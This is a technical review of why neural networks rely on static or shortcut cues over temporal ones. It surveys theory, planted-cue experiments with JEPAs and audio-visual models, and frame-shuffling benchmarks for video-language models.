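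The synthetic inputs combined a core feature that was right 90% of the time with a shortcut that was right less often. Shortcut bias is the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of a statistically optimal classifier, because even an optimal classifier makes some use of the weaker cue.

When a shortcut was 85% predictive but amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, nonlinear networks were clearly biased towards the shortcut, and the bias grew with depth. Linear networks were relatively unbiased. ResNet-18 was similarly biased on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, relying too much on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. On the Waterbirds dataset, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds whose background suggested the wrong label.

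Hermann and colleagues then used the NTK to analyse two-layer networks. In a linear network, amplifying one feature does not make the output more sensitive to it than to the other. In a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for any negative input, it does. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 when

$$a_1 \mu_1 > a_2 \mu_2,$$

where $a$ is the amplification and $\mu$ is a number that increases with predictivity. For features that are 85% and 90% predictive, $\mu$ is about 1.04 and 1.28. By this formula the weaker feature needs only about 1.24 times the amplification to come out ahead. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but says little about its size. The two sensitivities are derivatives of the same measure, and the first eight derivatives are equal for both features.

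Lim and colleagues find that linear networks prefer shortcuts, whereas Hermann and colleagues prove that linear networks are unbiased. These results need not conflict, because the two papers vary different properties of the data. Hermann and colleagues rescale a feature, and a linear network can cancel this completely, since doubling an input and halving its weight leaves the prediction unchanged. Lim and colleagues change how many examples carry a feature, which no rescaling can cancel. Hermann and colleagues also assume very little variance within each class, and under that condition the preference disappears from Lim and colleagues' formula. Finally, a preference that belongs to the best linear fit may not count as bias if bias means reliance beyond that of the optimal classifier.

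Availability explains reliance on static cues better than variance does, because it covers both how much a cue is repeated and how hard it is to extract. A background that fills most of every frame has high amplification, and a gesture the network must reconstruct from several frames is heavily nested. Hermann and colleagues experimented with vectors and still images, so applying availability to video is an inference, but it follows closely from their definitions.

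### A shortcut beside a combined cue

Both kernel analyses are limited because a network with a fixed kernel doesn't develop new internal features as it trains. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) removes this restriction for a two-layer ReLU network. Each input is a list of $d$ values, all either $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $y = -x_1 x_2$, which is $+1$ when the first two values differ and $-1$ when they match. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, and neither value alone helps predict the label. Sarcasm can work in a similar way, with the evidence lying in a mismatch between words and voice. Cheerful words in a flat voice may be sarcastic, and so may gloomy words in a cheerful voice.

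The third value, $x_3$, is the shortcut. It equals the label in the majority of examples (a share $1 - \lambda$) and is wrong in the remaining minority. All other values are noise. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if the minority is rare enough (a share well below $1/\log d$), accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as $d$ grows. This happens even when the training data would be enough to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

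The network's response to both cues grows at first, but the initial push towards the shortcut is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. Two effects then hold XOR back. First, each example's influence on training falls as the network becomes confident about it. This influence is proportional to $1/(1 + e^m)$, where $m$ is the margin, so an example with a margin of 3 has about a tenth of the influence it had at a margin of 0. The shortcut soon gives nearly every majority example a large margin. Minority examples still have a strong influence, but there are too few to compensate. Second, a ReLU network can represent XOR only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ help determine which units are active. When the shortcut's weight is very large, the shortcut determines this almost alone.

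With more exceptions the outcome can change. In simulations with a larger constant minority share, some units learned XOR later in training, while others kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a simplified model with one unit, in which the response to XOR grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1 - \lambda)\log\frac{1 - \lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples contradict the shortcut and 0.09 when 1% do. In this simplified model, the network learns XOR more slowly when exceptions are rare, but it still learns it. If the shortcut were right in every training example, the network would have no exceptions to learn from, and accuracy on similar data wouldn't reveal its reliance on the shortcut.

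### Competition between channels

Similar mathematics applies when two features arrive through different channels. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) analyses linear networks that combine two channels late in the network. Early in training, these networks use only the channel with the larger covariance with the label, which isn't always the more useful one. Suppose $y = x_A + 3x_B$, where $x_A$ has variance 4 and $x_B$ has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The covariances with the label are 4 and 3, so the network learns channel A first, although channel B accounts for 9/13 of the label's variance.

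For nonlinear networks, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that one channel can keep another from developing. In their model each of $K$ classes has its own feature in each of two channels, and occasionally one channel's evidence is too weak to identify the class. An encoder with one layer processes each channel, and the network adds the results. For each class, let $\Gamma$ measure how well an encoder has picked up the relevant feature. Early in training it grows roughly as

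$$\Gamma_{t+1} \approx \Gamma_t + \eta A\, \Gamma_t^{\,q-1}, \qquad q \ge 3,$$

where $A$ is roughly constant. Since growth depends on a power of the current value, small initial differences can become very large. With $q = 3$ and equal values of $A$, suppose the two encoders start at 0.0011 and 0.0010. By the time the first reaches 1, the second is only at about 0.011. At that point the first channel starts to reduce the loss, and the second stays near its starting level until training is almost complete. The stronger channel usually wins, but random starting weights sometimes favour the weaker one.

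Each encoder trained alone would fail only on examples where its own channel is too weak. Joint training gives roughly a weighted average of the two encoders' error rates. If audio alone has 2% errors and video alone 6%, and audio wins for three quarters of the classes, the joint network makes about 3% errors, which is worse than audio alone. Huang and colleagues also prove that a losing encoder, tested separately, has an error of at least $1/K$, which they describe as almost random guessing. That description seems too strong, because random guessing among $K$ classes is wrong $(K-1)/K$ of the time, while always missing one class gives an error of $1/K$.

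Later papers explain the same failure differently. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) argues that networks learn fewer features from each channel when trained on the channels jointly than when trained on them separately. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) attributes the failure to fusion-layer units that mix features from several channels, and to networks' tendency to learn simple representations.

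Some measurements fit these theories. In *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025), the visual part of an audio-visual network stayed below 48% accuracy when trained jointly, compared with 53.4% when trained alone. In *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026), Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos found that text quickly reached the lowest loss in a run on MOSI, while the audio and visual losses stayed largely flat.

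The loss of accuracy in sentiment analysis seems small, however. When Kaffeza and colleagues trained each encoder of their three-channel network separately before joint training, accuracy rose from 74.87% to 75.65% on MOSI and from 44.46% to 44.65% on the larger MOSEI. Methods designed to balance the channels gave no reliable gain. They argue that these methods conflate how fast a network fits a channel with how much the channel helps it predict. Text may dominate simply because it contains most of the usable evidence.

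Competition between channels leads a network to rely on one modality over others, but this doesn't establish that it relies on static cues. The text channel can dominate because of a static cue, such as a review's topic, or a temporal one, such as the order in which opinions appear.

### Correlation and scale

None of these mechanisms turns variance alone into a shortcut. In the linear model, a static input with no correlation with the label has $w_i^* = 0$. However large its variance, gradient descent has nothing to fit, and a weight that starts at zero stays there. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition that combines correlation with strength. In their NTK analysis, a network learns the spurious feature first when

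$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c,$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At $\alpha = 0.95$ the spurious feature has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature, but at $\alpha = 0.6$ it has to be more than five times as strong. At $\alpha = 0.5$, where there is no correlation, no amount of strength is enough. Fazla and Hashemi deliberately leave "strength" without a strict definition, so the condition is hard to check on real data.

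In a small dataset, a static factor can correlate with the label by chance. MOSI has 2,199 utterances but only 93 videos, so a speaker's voice or shirt takes at most about 93 independent values. If all of a reviewer's utterances had the same label, an irrelevant trait would typically show a chance correlation of about $1/\sqrt{93}$, or 0.10, compared with about $1/\sqrt{2199}$, or 0.02, for a dynamic feature that varied independently between utterances. This may be the best theoretical reason to expect static shortcuts in sentiment analysis in particular, and it implies that adding speakers should help more than adding clips of the same speakers.

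No proof covers a full-scale multimodal model. The theorems describe linear or shallow networks, simple artificial data and training from random weights. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) warns that conclusions from wide, shallow networks do not transfer to the deep networks people use. Its experiments also suggest that networks integrate channels better if they train on all of them from the start. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) supports this at a much larger scale. With a fixed budget of a trillion tokens, joint training did better on visual tasks than all six ways of training on language, visual understanding and image generation in sequence. This shows that separating the channels during training can do more harm than good, but it doesn't refute the theory of competition, because the comparison didn't include a network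 trained on vision alone.

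## Experiments with planted cues

In ordinary video, it is hard to know which cues correlate with the label and how strongly. Researchers can avoid this by building the data themselves and choosing which factor stays constant through a clip, which one determines the label, and how often the two agree. If they change one of these and the network's behaviour changes, they know the cause.

Some of these experiments train the network without labels, by having it predict what comes next in a clip. Many video encoders are pretrained this way. A static cue can still act as a shortcut, because the network may use it to meet the training objective while its representation loses information that a later task needs.

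### A moving dot over fixed noise

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, built clips of a blurred dot moving around a square. Each clip has 17 frames of 28 by 28 pixels, and the network also receives the 16 moves that take the dot from frame to frame. The background is noise, either random pixels or a small photograph, which either changes every frame or stays fixed within a clip and differs between clips. The fixed noise is a static factor, and the dot's position is the dynamic factor that matters.

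The network, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicted the next frame's representation from the current frame's representation and the dot's next move. It did not have to reconstruct the pixels, so its representations could in principle leave out the noise. After training the network on a million clips, Sobal and colleagues froze it and fitted a linear probe, a single layer that predicts the dot's position from the representation.

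The probe located the dot well when the noise changed every frame, but failed when the noise was fixed. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, since the experiment tried 100 random settings for each type and level of noise. The dot was also visible enough to learn, because a network trained to reconstruct the pixels handled both kinds of noise as long as the noise was at most 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

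In a second experiment, they replaced the noise with two extra dots. One dot followed the moves given to the network, one moved at random, and one stayed still. The numbers are the probe's errors, so lower is better:

| Training method | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
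| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Supervised | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The JEPA favoured the stationary dot whether its training objective was VICReg or SimCLR. Sobal and colleagues say that both objectives failed to capture the moving dots, which seems slightly too strong for SimCLR. Its error of 0.193 is close to the 0.180 that the supervised network reached on the random dot, whose moves no network could predict. SimCLR may have kept each dot's starting position, which is constant for the clip, and discarded the moves.

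Inverse dynamics trains the network to infer the move from two consecutive representations. To do this, the network must encode the controlled dot, but it doesn't need to encode the stationary one.

### Why contrasting clips rewards the fixed pattern

SimCLR works like an identification test. For each clip $n$ in a batch, the network predicts the next representation $\hat{z}_n$. It then has to pick out the true one, $z_n$, from those of all the clips at the same moment. If $\mathrm{sim}$ is a similarity score, the loss is

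$$\ell_n = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(\hat{z}_n, z_n)}}{\sum_m e^{\mathrm{sim}(\hat{z}_n, z_m)}}.$$

The loss is low when the prediction is similar to the clip's own next representation and unlike everyone else's.

Suppose the encoder copies the fixed noise and ignores the dot. The noise is the same in the next frame, so the predictor can match the next representation perfectly by copying its input. Every other clip has different noise, so its representation differs from the prediction. In a batch of 256 clips, with a score of 10 for the true match and 0 for the rest, the loss is $\log(1 + 255/e^{10})$, or about 0.01.

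If the encoder tracks only the dot, it has to find the dot in the noise, and the predictor has to learn how each move shifts it. Even if both do this perfectly, some other clips will have their dot in nearly the same place. If position narrows the choice to ten equally good candidates, the loss is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. A pattern of random pixels identifies the clip much better because it has 784 independent values, while a dot's position has only two.

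VICReg penalises prediction errors instead of training the network to pick out a clip. It also penalises representations whose values vary too little across clips or correlate with each other. A network that copies the noise avoids all three penalties, because its prediction error is zero, the noise varies between clips, and the noise pixels are independent. The total loss is therefore zero, although the representation contains nothing about the dot.

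Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, point out that this argument shows only that ignoring the dot can reach the lowest loss, not that training will favor this solution. They call the outcome slow-feature collapse, in which the representation stays constant within every clip. They also prove that the problem isn't limited to VICReg. If backgrounds vary enough between clips, an encoder that reads only the background can satisfy any penalty on the overall distribution of single representations. Preventing the collapse requires a loss term that compares representations at different times.

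### Drawing the contrasts from the same clip

Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, covered the cases between noise that changes every frame and noise that never changes. Each pixel's deviation from the average carries over to the next frame, multiplied by a number $\alpha$ between 0 (new noise every frame) and 1 (a fixed pattern), and fresh noise makes up the rest. The noise lasts for roughly $\tau = -1/\ln \alpha$ frames.

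With the usual contrast between clips, the probe's error rose steadily as the noise lasted longer, approaching the level of random guessing once the noise outlasted the clip. Longer clips did not help, because a pattern that persists through a longer clip still identifies it. This conclusion rests on about 17,500 training runs, and the reported result for each condition is the best of 50 settings.

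They found the same failure with a very different network, trained on films of a real pendulum with added noise. One version compressed each pair of frames to two numbers, so they could plot the result. With no noise or changing noise, the points formed a ring, and position around the ring followed the pendulum's angle. With fixed noise, the ring broke into separate clusters for different clips. Each clip still traced an arc that followed the swing, but the arcs didn't line up. The representation therefore kept some of the motion, but in a form that a probe fitted across clips could not use.

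Their repair changes only the comparison. Instead of picking the true next representation from those of other clips, the network picks it from other moments in the same clip. Suppose the fixed noise adds the same amount $c$ to every similarity score, and the dot adds $g_t$ at moment $t$. Then

$$\frac{e^{c + g_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{c + g_{t'}}} = \frac{e^{g_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{g_{t'}}}.$$

The noise cancels, so encoding it can't lower the loss. With this change, the probe's error under fixed noise was about as low as a supervised network's for both the dot and the pendulum.

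The repair works least well when the noise lasts about as long as the clip, which for 17 frames means an $\alpha$ of about 0.94. The noise is then predictable from frame to frame but changes enough over the clip to distinguish one moment from another. The extra error was small until the noise was more than about twice as bright as the dot. It shrank with longer clips but never disappeared.

Gulati and Nemenman also note that each clip has to cover enough of the possible positions. Periodic motion is another problem, because when a pendulum returns to the same angle, the loss trains the network to separate two identical states. They tested only contrastive losses.

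Another drawback of this cancellation is that comparing moments within a clip doesn't train the network to encode any static factor, including useful ones. In the film reviewer example, training would no longer reward encoding the timbre or the topic of the review.

### Predictability and slowness

Fixed noise is slow and easy to predict, so the dot experiment with noise doesn't show which property matters. In *Predictive Closure*, Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) argue that predictability is the property that matters, and that researchers should judge it for sets of features together. Their example is a traffic light beside a waiting cyclist. The light's next colour may be impossible to predict, but its current colour helps predict whether the cyclist will ride, so there is a reason to include the light in a representation that includes the cyclist.

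Let $Y_t(S)$ be the values of a set of features $S$ at time $t$. Under idealised assumptions, including a fixed amount of information that the representation must hold, they show that a JEPA's objective favours the set with the largest

$$I\left(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\right),$$

which is the mutual information between the set's current and next values. In other words, the best set is the one that tells most about its own future. They call this set the predictive closure. A fixed background predicts itself perfectly, so it is an excellent candidate. Noise that changes every frame predicts nothing and takes up room, so the network drops it.

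The test of the traffic-light case used two images and a small coloured patch. In each step, one of the images was replaced, and with probability $q$ the patch's colour determined which one. As $q$ rose, a probe could read the colour more accurately from the representation, even though the next colour was always random. In another test, strengthening the links between one pair of images weakened the representation of a second pair that had not changed.

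These tests used a representation of only three numbers, so that features had to compete for space. The results support the predicted direction of the effects, but Levy and colleagues leave measuring their size in large models on natural data to future work.

The three-dot experiment is harder to explain by predictability. The network had access to the controlled dot's moves, so it could in principle predict that dot's next position but not the random dot's. If predictability alone determined the error, the controlled dot should have had the lower error, but the two dots' errors were almost the same under both objectives. Both dots moved at similar speeds, so the slowness account fits this result at least as well.

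How easy a prediction is to learn may also affect which encoder training finds. Copying a stationary dot's position is easier than learning how each move affects a moving dot. Zhang and colleagues' theorem is compatible with this, since it allows several encoders to reach zero prediction error and does not determine which of them training will find.

Predictive training can also lose an important cue if the cue is hard to predict. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) studied a visual cue that determined which action earned a reward but changed at random. A probe could barely recover the cue from the learned representation. Inverse dynamics didn't solve this, because the agent's actions carried no information about the cue. Predictive pretraining could likewise lose a sudden hesitation by the film reviewer, unless the hesitation helped predict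 what the reviewer did next.

### When colour predicts the sound

Planted cues can also show how static reliance arises in supervised training across channels. Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026), in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, studied networks that predict sound from video. In their causal model, an event $e$, such as a cup hitting the floor, affects both the picture and the sound. The scene $s$, such as the distance to the cup, affects the sound. Appearance $n$, such as colour, affects only the picture:

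$$x_{\text{video}} = g_v(e, n) + \text{noise}, \qquad x_{\text{audio}} = g_a(e, s) + \text{noise}.$$

The right prediction is the average sound for that event and scene, $\mu(e, s)$. Suppose that in training each event always has its own colour, so $n = \pi(e)$ for some one-to-one rule $\pi$. A network could then infer the event from the colour and predict $\mu(\pi^{-1}(n), s)$. This gives the same output as the right rule on every training example, so the two have the same training error.

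In a shifted test where colour is independent of the event, the shortcut produces the sound of whichever event usually has that colour. Its extra error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert \mu(e', s) - \mu(e, s) \right\rVert^2,$$

where $e'$ is the event that the colour suggests. The proof is simple, but it establishes that more data of the same kind can't settle which rule the network learns.

Xu and colleagues then varied how often colour and event agreed. The simplest version had eight events and eight appearances, and used short lists of numbers for the video and sound. They made the event's signal weaker than the appearance's. Error on ordinary test data stayed at about 0.001, but error on the shifted test was 0.0013 when the planted correlation was 50%, 0.0026 at 95%, and 0.18 at 100%.

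This looks like a sudden jump, but it depends on how long the network trains. In a second set of runs, the shifted-test errors were:

| Planted correlation | 400 steps | 1,500 steps | 6,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0099 | 0.0028 | 0.0012 |
| 99% | 0.0519 | 0.0216 | 0.0015 |
| 100% | 0.1046 | 0.1131 | 0.1320 |

More training helps the network find the right rule as long as some examples contradict the colour. Without such examples, more training slightly increases the error, and increasing the number of parameters from 2,700 to 1.1 million leaves it roughly unchanged.

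The result at 95% is less reassuring than it looks, because the training data were practically unlimited. In the first set of runs, the network trained for 3,000 steps with 256 generated examples per step, and the colour was wrong in about 34,000 of those examples. The same rate in a dataset the size of MOSI would give about 96. A network trained repeatedly on those 96 could memorise them and keep using the shortcut for everything else.

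### Easy and hard motion

The proof shows that training can't distinguish the two rules under perfect confounding, but not that the network will learn the wrong one. Xu and colleagues tested whether it does, using handwritten digits that moved in one of eight directions. The direction determined the sound, and each direction had its own colour in training. Starting positions were random, so the digit's position in a single frame did not reveal the direction.

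The network's accuracy on the shifted test was 1.00 when the digits moved a long way and the frames were clean. It had learned the motion even though colour would have worked just as well. Accuracy fell to 0.21, compared with 0.125 for chance, when the digits moved only a short way through noisy frames. Accuracy on ordinary test data was 1.00 in both cases.

Making the motion harder to read was enough to switch the network from one cue to the other, which fits Hermann and colleagues' idea of availability. But it isn't always obvious in advance which motion is easy to read. In a similar test with a plain coloured blob, accuracy fell to 0.52.

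### Consistency training

To remove the shortcut, Xu and colleagues add a static swap to training. They change the colour of a clip to make $x'_{\text{video}}$, leave the event alone, and penalise the network if its predicted sound changes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left\lVert f(x_{\text{video}}, s) - x_{\text{audio}} \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \left\lVert f(x_{\text{video}}, s) - f(x'_{\text{video}}, s) \right\rVert^2.$$

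They prove that, among predictors whose output never changes under the swap, the one with the lowest training error is the right rule and also has the lowest error on the shifted test. As they acknowledge, this nearly follows from the definitions. A predictor that can't use colour can use only the event and the scene. They also assume that researchers know every misleading cue and can change it without changing the event.

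In the sweep, consistency training kept the shifted-test error at about 0.002 even at 100%. On the hard moving digits, it raised accuracy from 0.21 to 0.995. When every clip had a label, training on the recoloured clips with their original sounds worked equally well without the consistency loss, so the benefit came from the swap itself. The consistency loss did better only when labels were scarce, because it can also use clips without sound.

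Leaving one cue unswapped can remove the whole benefit of swapping the others. When four appearance cues each predicted the event perfectly, swapping three of them left the error high because the network could still use the fourth. Unswapped cues mattered less when the cues were imperfect. With three cues that were each 80% reliable, swapping just one cut the error from 0.0040 to 0.0005.

Changing the architecture alone did not work. Xu and colleagues tried a network that splits its representation into a part shared with the sound and a part private to the video, but it failed as badly as the ordinary network because the shared part could encode colour. Meng and colleagues' proposal to separate static from temporal information before fusion may have the same problem, although their network, unlike Xu's, uses time to make the separation.

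### From planted cues to natural data

These experiments show that static reliance can come from the training data and objective alone, and they identify conditions that produce it. They can't show how common it is, because the researchers chose how strong the correlation was and how hard the real cue was to read. Estimating that would require measuring both in real datasets.

The overall correlation between a cue and the label may understate the risk that a model relies on the cue. When Xu and colleagues perfectly confounded half of the events, the shifted-test error was 0.0488 on the confounded half and 0.0012 on the other half. Similarly, in a sentiment dataset, voice might predict sentiment only moderately across all speakers, but perfectly for a reviewer whose clips are all negative.

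Some experiments plant more realistic cues. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann and colleagues (2026) put a wooden tabletop behind four simulated control tasks, with a different crop of the wood for each run. Planning success fell substantially for a standard JEPA, especially on two of the tasks.

The best evidence that slow-feature collapse also happens without planted cues comes from DROID, a collection of real robot videos in which the room, lighting and objects change from clip to clip. Zhang and colleagues scored planned arm movements on a scale where 0% is no better than keeping the arm still and 100% matches the expert. Without inverse dynamics, the JEPA collapsed, with less than 2% of the variance in its representations occurring within clips, and its plans were useless. With inverse dynamics, a comparable model scored about 31%.

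Rewarding the representation for changing over time prevented the collapse without needing a record of the robot's actions. But the plans still scored no better than keeping the arm still. This is discouraging for training on ordinary video of people talking, which has no record of actions.

For an existing multimodal model, the evidence is much less clear. Xu and colleagues tested MMAudio, which generates sound for silent video, on 24 real clips. They edited each clip and used another model to check whether the main sound had changed category. Turning the video grey changed the category 62% of the time, and rotating its colours did so 54% of the time. Plain noise of the same strength changed it 60% and 65% of the time, respectively. MMAudio is clearly sensitive to edits that shouldn't affect the sound, but the test gives no reason to think it is especially sensitive to colour.

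Consistency training on MMAudio had a similarly broad effect. On a separate set of clips, the rate of category changes fell from 71% to 54% for grey video, but stayed at about 63% for rotated colours. The rate also fell from 58% to 43% for clips played backwards, so the model became less responsive to a change in motion.

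## Tests that scramble or remove time order

Experiments with planted cues need specially built data, but anyone can shuffle the frames of an ordinary clip and give the result to an existing model. On most video benchmarks, shuffling barely changes accuracy. The more careful tests indicate that some models do use time order when a question depends on it, though much less reliably than people do. These tests don't support the broader conclusion, which several researchers have drawn from the small change in accuracy, that current models ignore time order.

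### Early shuffle and single-frame tests

Researchers questioned whether video networks use time even before today's multimodal models existed. In 2018, Huang and colleagues found that real movement added little to C3D's accuracy. In 2019, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues found that people needed correctly ordered frames for only a small share of actions.

Lei, Berg and Bansal (2023) found the same weakness in tests that combine video and language. In *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, they trained a model on one frame of a clip at a time. At test time, the model received several frames without information about their order, and it still matched or beat models trained on several frames.

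Research on text has found similar results. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, pretrained language models on sentences with the words in random order. After fine-tuning on normal sentences, the models still did well on many standard tasks. This suggested that the tasks depended little on word order, even though word order clearly matters to the meaning of a sentence.

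### Shuffled frames on current benchmarks

*What Happens When* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaVA-OneVision, an open model that answers questions about video, in versions with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. With shuffled frames, both versions kept at least 82.7% of their accuracy on every benchmark. (The paper's text mentions nine benchmarks, but its table of ratios lists eight.) The lowest figure was on TVBench, whose designers meant it to require temporal understanding. On LongVideoBench, accuracy rose slightly.

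These ratios understate the effect of shuffling because they include accuracy that a model could get by guessing, which shuffling doesn't reduce. On TemporalBench, where each question has two options, the smaller model scored about 60.5% with the video in order and about 58.8% with it shuffled, so it kept 97% of its accuracy. But its margin over the 50% expected by chance fell from 10.5 points to 8.8, so it kept only 84% of that margin.

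*Video-Index* (2026) covers many more benchmarks and tests a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, alongside the open Qwen3-VL-8B. Across 51 benchmarks, the models kept a median of 96% of their full-video accuracy when they received 32 frames in random order. They kept 78% when they received a continuous tenth of the video, so missing most of the content reduced accuracy more than losing the order did.

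A single frame brought Gemini 3.5 Flash close to the reference accuracy on only 8 of 78 benchmarks. Of those 78, 27 failed at the stage that tested single frames and separately written captions of the frames, so the 96% seems to describe the remaining 51.

Benchmarks about brief events show larger effects. In *Moment-Video* (2026), shuffling cut the accuracy of three open models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families by 7.9, 2.4 and 5.2 points. These losses are large relative to the models' low starting scores. The Qwen model fell from 27.3% to 19.4%, keeping only 71% of its accuracy. Removing the frames that showed the key event lowered accuracy more, by 7.7 to 15 points on a subset of the questions.

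The effect of shuffling also varied by type of question, which the average does not show. On questions about whether an event was visible, Gemma's accuracy rose slightly after shuffling, from 32.6% to 34.1%. In another category, it fell by more than half, from 17.2% to 8.1%.

### What a small drop can mean

If a model's accuracy holds up when video frames are shuffled, the model may be ignoring order, or the questions may not require it. The model may also be able to work out the original order from the frames themselves. A candle gets shorter as it burns, so a person could easily sort shuffled photographs of it. A model that did the same would keep its accuracy by using order, but its score would look like that of a model that ignores order.

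A study of facial expressions shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, compared general vision-language models with two specialised classifiers on two sets of emotional video clips, DFEW and MAFW. The scores are macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each emotion and then averages over emotions, with 1 as the maximum:

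| Model | DFEW, in order | DFEW, shuffled | MAFW, in order | MAFW, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-DFER (specialised) | 0.5645 | 0.4802 | 0.3602 | 0.3041 |
| HiCMAE (specialised) | 0.5725 | 0.4797 | 0.3993 | 0.3345 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.5511 | 0.5538 | 0.2738 | 0.2615 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.6008 | 0.5778 | 0.3758 | 0.3626 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 0.2969 | 0.2712 | 0.1438 | 0.1382 |

The specialised models lost about 15% of their scores, while the general models lost little or nothing. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the general models treat a video as a "bag of frames" and that their architecture causes this failure.

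The scores are consistent with that but don't establish it. On DFEW, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with shuffled frames than either specialised model did with ordered ones. A model can therefore score competitively on this dataset without the right order, which may partly explain why Qwen3-VL's score didn't change. The specialised models had also been fine-tuned on ordered clips of the same kind, so the jumps in a shuffled clip may have disrupted them more.

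Sampling is another problem because the general models apparently received about one frame per second, and a micro-expression lasts between a quarter and half a second. If the sampled frames miss the expression, shuffling them can't show whether the model would have used it. When Agarwal and colleagues added written descriptions of the movements between sampled frames, Qwen2.5-VL's score on DFEW rose from 0.455 to 0.482. The gaps evidently held useful information, although a single well-timed frame could have captured some of it, such as a brief smile.

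### Training with checkable rewards

If models ignore order because nothing in training requires it, rewarding correct answers to questions about events might teach them to use it. Sadhu and Cooper (2026) tested this idea in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video—Language Models About Time?* on four open models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In this method, a program checks each answer, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

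One training recipe used questions about simulated collisions from the CLEVRER dataset. Another used tasks made from unlabelled real video, such as putting shuffled groups of frames back in order or telling forward from backward playback. A third mixed the two, and one model also trained on the collision questions together with questions about real videos. Sadhu and Cooper then tested the models with eight frames in order, the same frames shuffled, and no frames at all.

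Of 41 confidence intervals (95%) for the advantage of true order over shuffled order, 38 included zero. Even if order never made a difference, about two of the 41 would exclude zero by chance, so the three that did are weak evidence of an effect. But the median interval was 10.2 points wide, too wide to reliably detect an advantage of three or four points. Sadhu and Cooper note that an interval containing zero doesn't establish equivalence, and that the state of the objects in shuffled frames can still reveal chronology.

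The clearest positive result came from the smaller Qwen3-VL model after training on collisions, which answered 35.2% of the collision questions correctly with ordered frames and 22.9% with shuffled ones. Oddly, training explicitly on ordering produced higher scores but no clear advantage from order, with 50.5% correct on ordered frames and 49.5% on shuffled ones. With only 105 test questions and one training run per recipe, this difference between the recipes could well be noise.

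Training improved the larger Qwen3-VL model's score on the collision questions by 4.8 points when it saw ordered frames and by 10.5 points when it saw no video, so some of what it learned must have concerned the format of the questions or which answers were likely. The same training cut its accuracy on questions about real videos from 70.7% to 44.0%, but mixing in the real-video tasks reduced that loss to 2.7 points.

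Sadhu and Cooper also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same collision data, using three runs of each. Supervised fine-tuning gave higher accuracy, 71.3% against 67.4%. The results were too uncertain to show which method made models benefit more from time order.

### Clips that share their frames but not their answers

The explanation that a question doesn't need order can be ruled out by design. Take two clips made of the same frames in different orders, and ask a question whose answer differs between them. If a model's output $f$ depends only on which frames it receives, then for any reordering $\pi$,

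$$f(x_1, \dots, x_T) = f(x_{\pi(1)}, \dots, x_{\pi(T)}).$$

A model that ignores frame order must give the same answer for two clips that contain the same frames in different orders. If the task is to tell the clips apart, it gets one right and one wrong, so its accuracy is 50% however well it recognises the people and objects. Sorting the frames by their content doesn't help, because the sorted result is the same for both clips.

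*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 test cases. Each has two videos with matching people, objects and background, and two questions whose answers flip between the videos. In one case, a person shakes a cup in one video and holds it still in the other. The main score counts a case as correct only if the model answers both questions correctly for both videos.

People scored 98.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 48.2% and GPT-5 46.3%. These models have since had successors, but the tests of what GPT-5 used remain informative:

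| Input to GPT-5 | Accuracy per question | All four correct |
|---|---|---|
| Frames in order | 77.3% | 46.3% |
| One random frame | 52.2% | 4.5% |
| Shuffled frames | 49.6% | 3.0% |
| Question only | 47.3% | 1.5% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 6.3% |

Scores in the last column can fall below chance because a model that answers consistently but can't tell the videos apart never gets all four right, while random guessing occasionally does.

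Li, Zhao and colleagues' description of even the best models as largely "time-blind" seems too strong for GPT-5. It answered 77% of questions correctly with ordered frames and fell to chance without the order, so it must have used order for many of them. The all-four score is also strict. A model that had a 77.3% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would get all four right only about 36% of the time.

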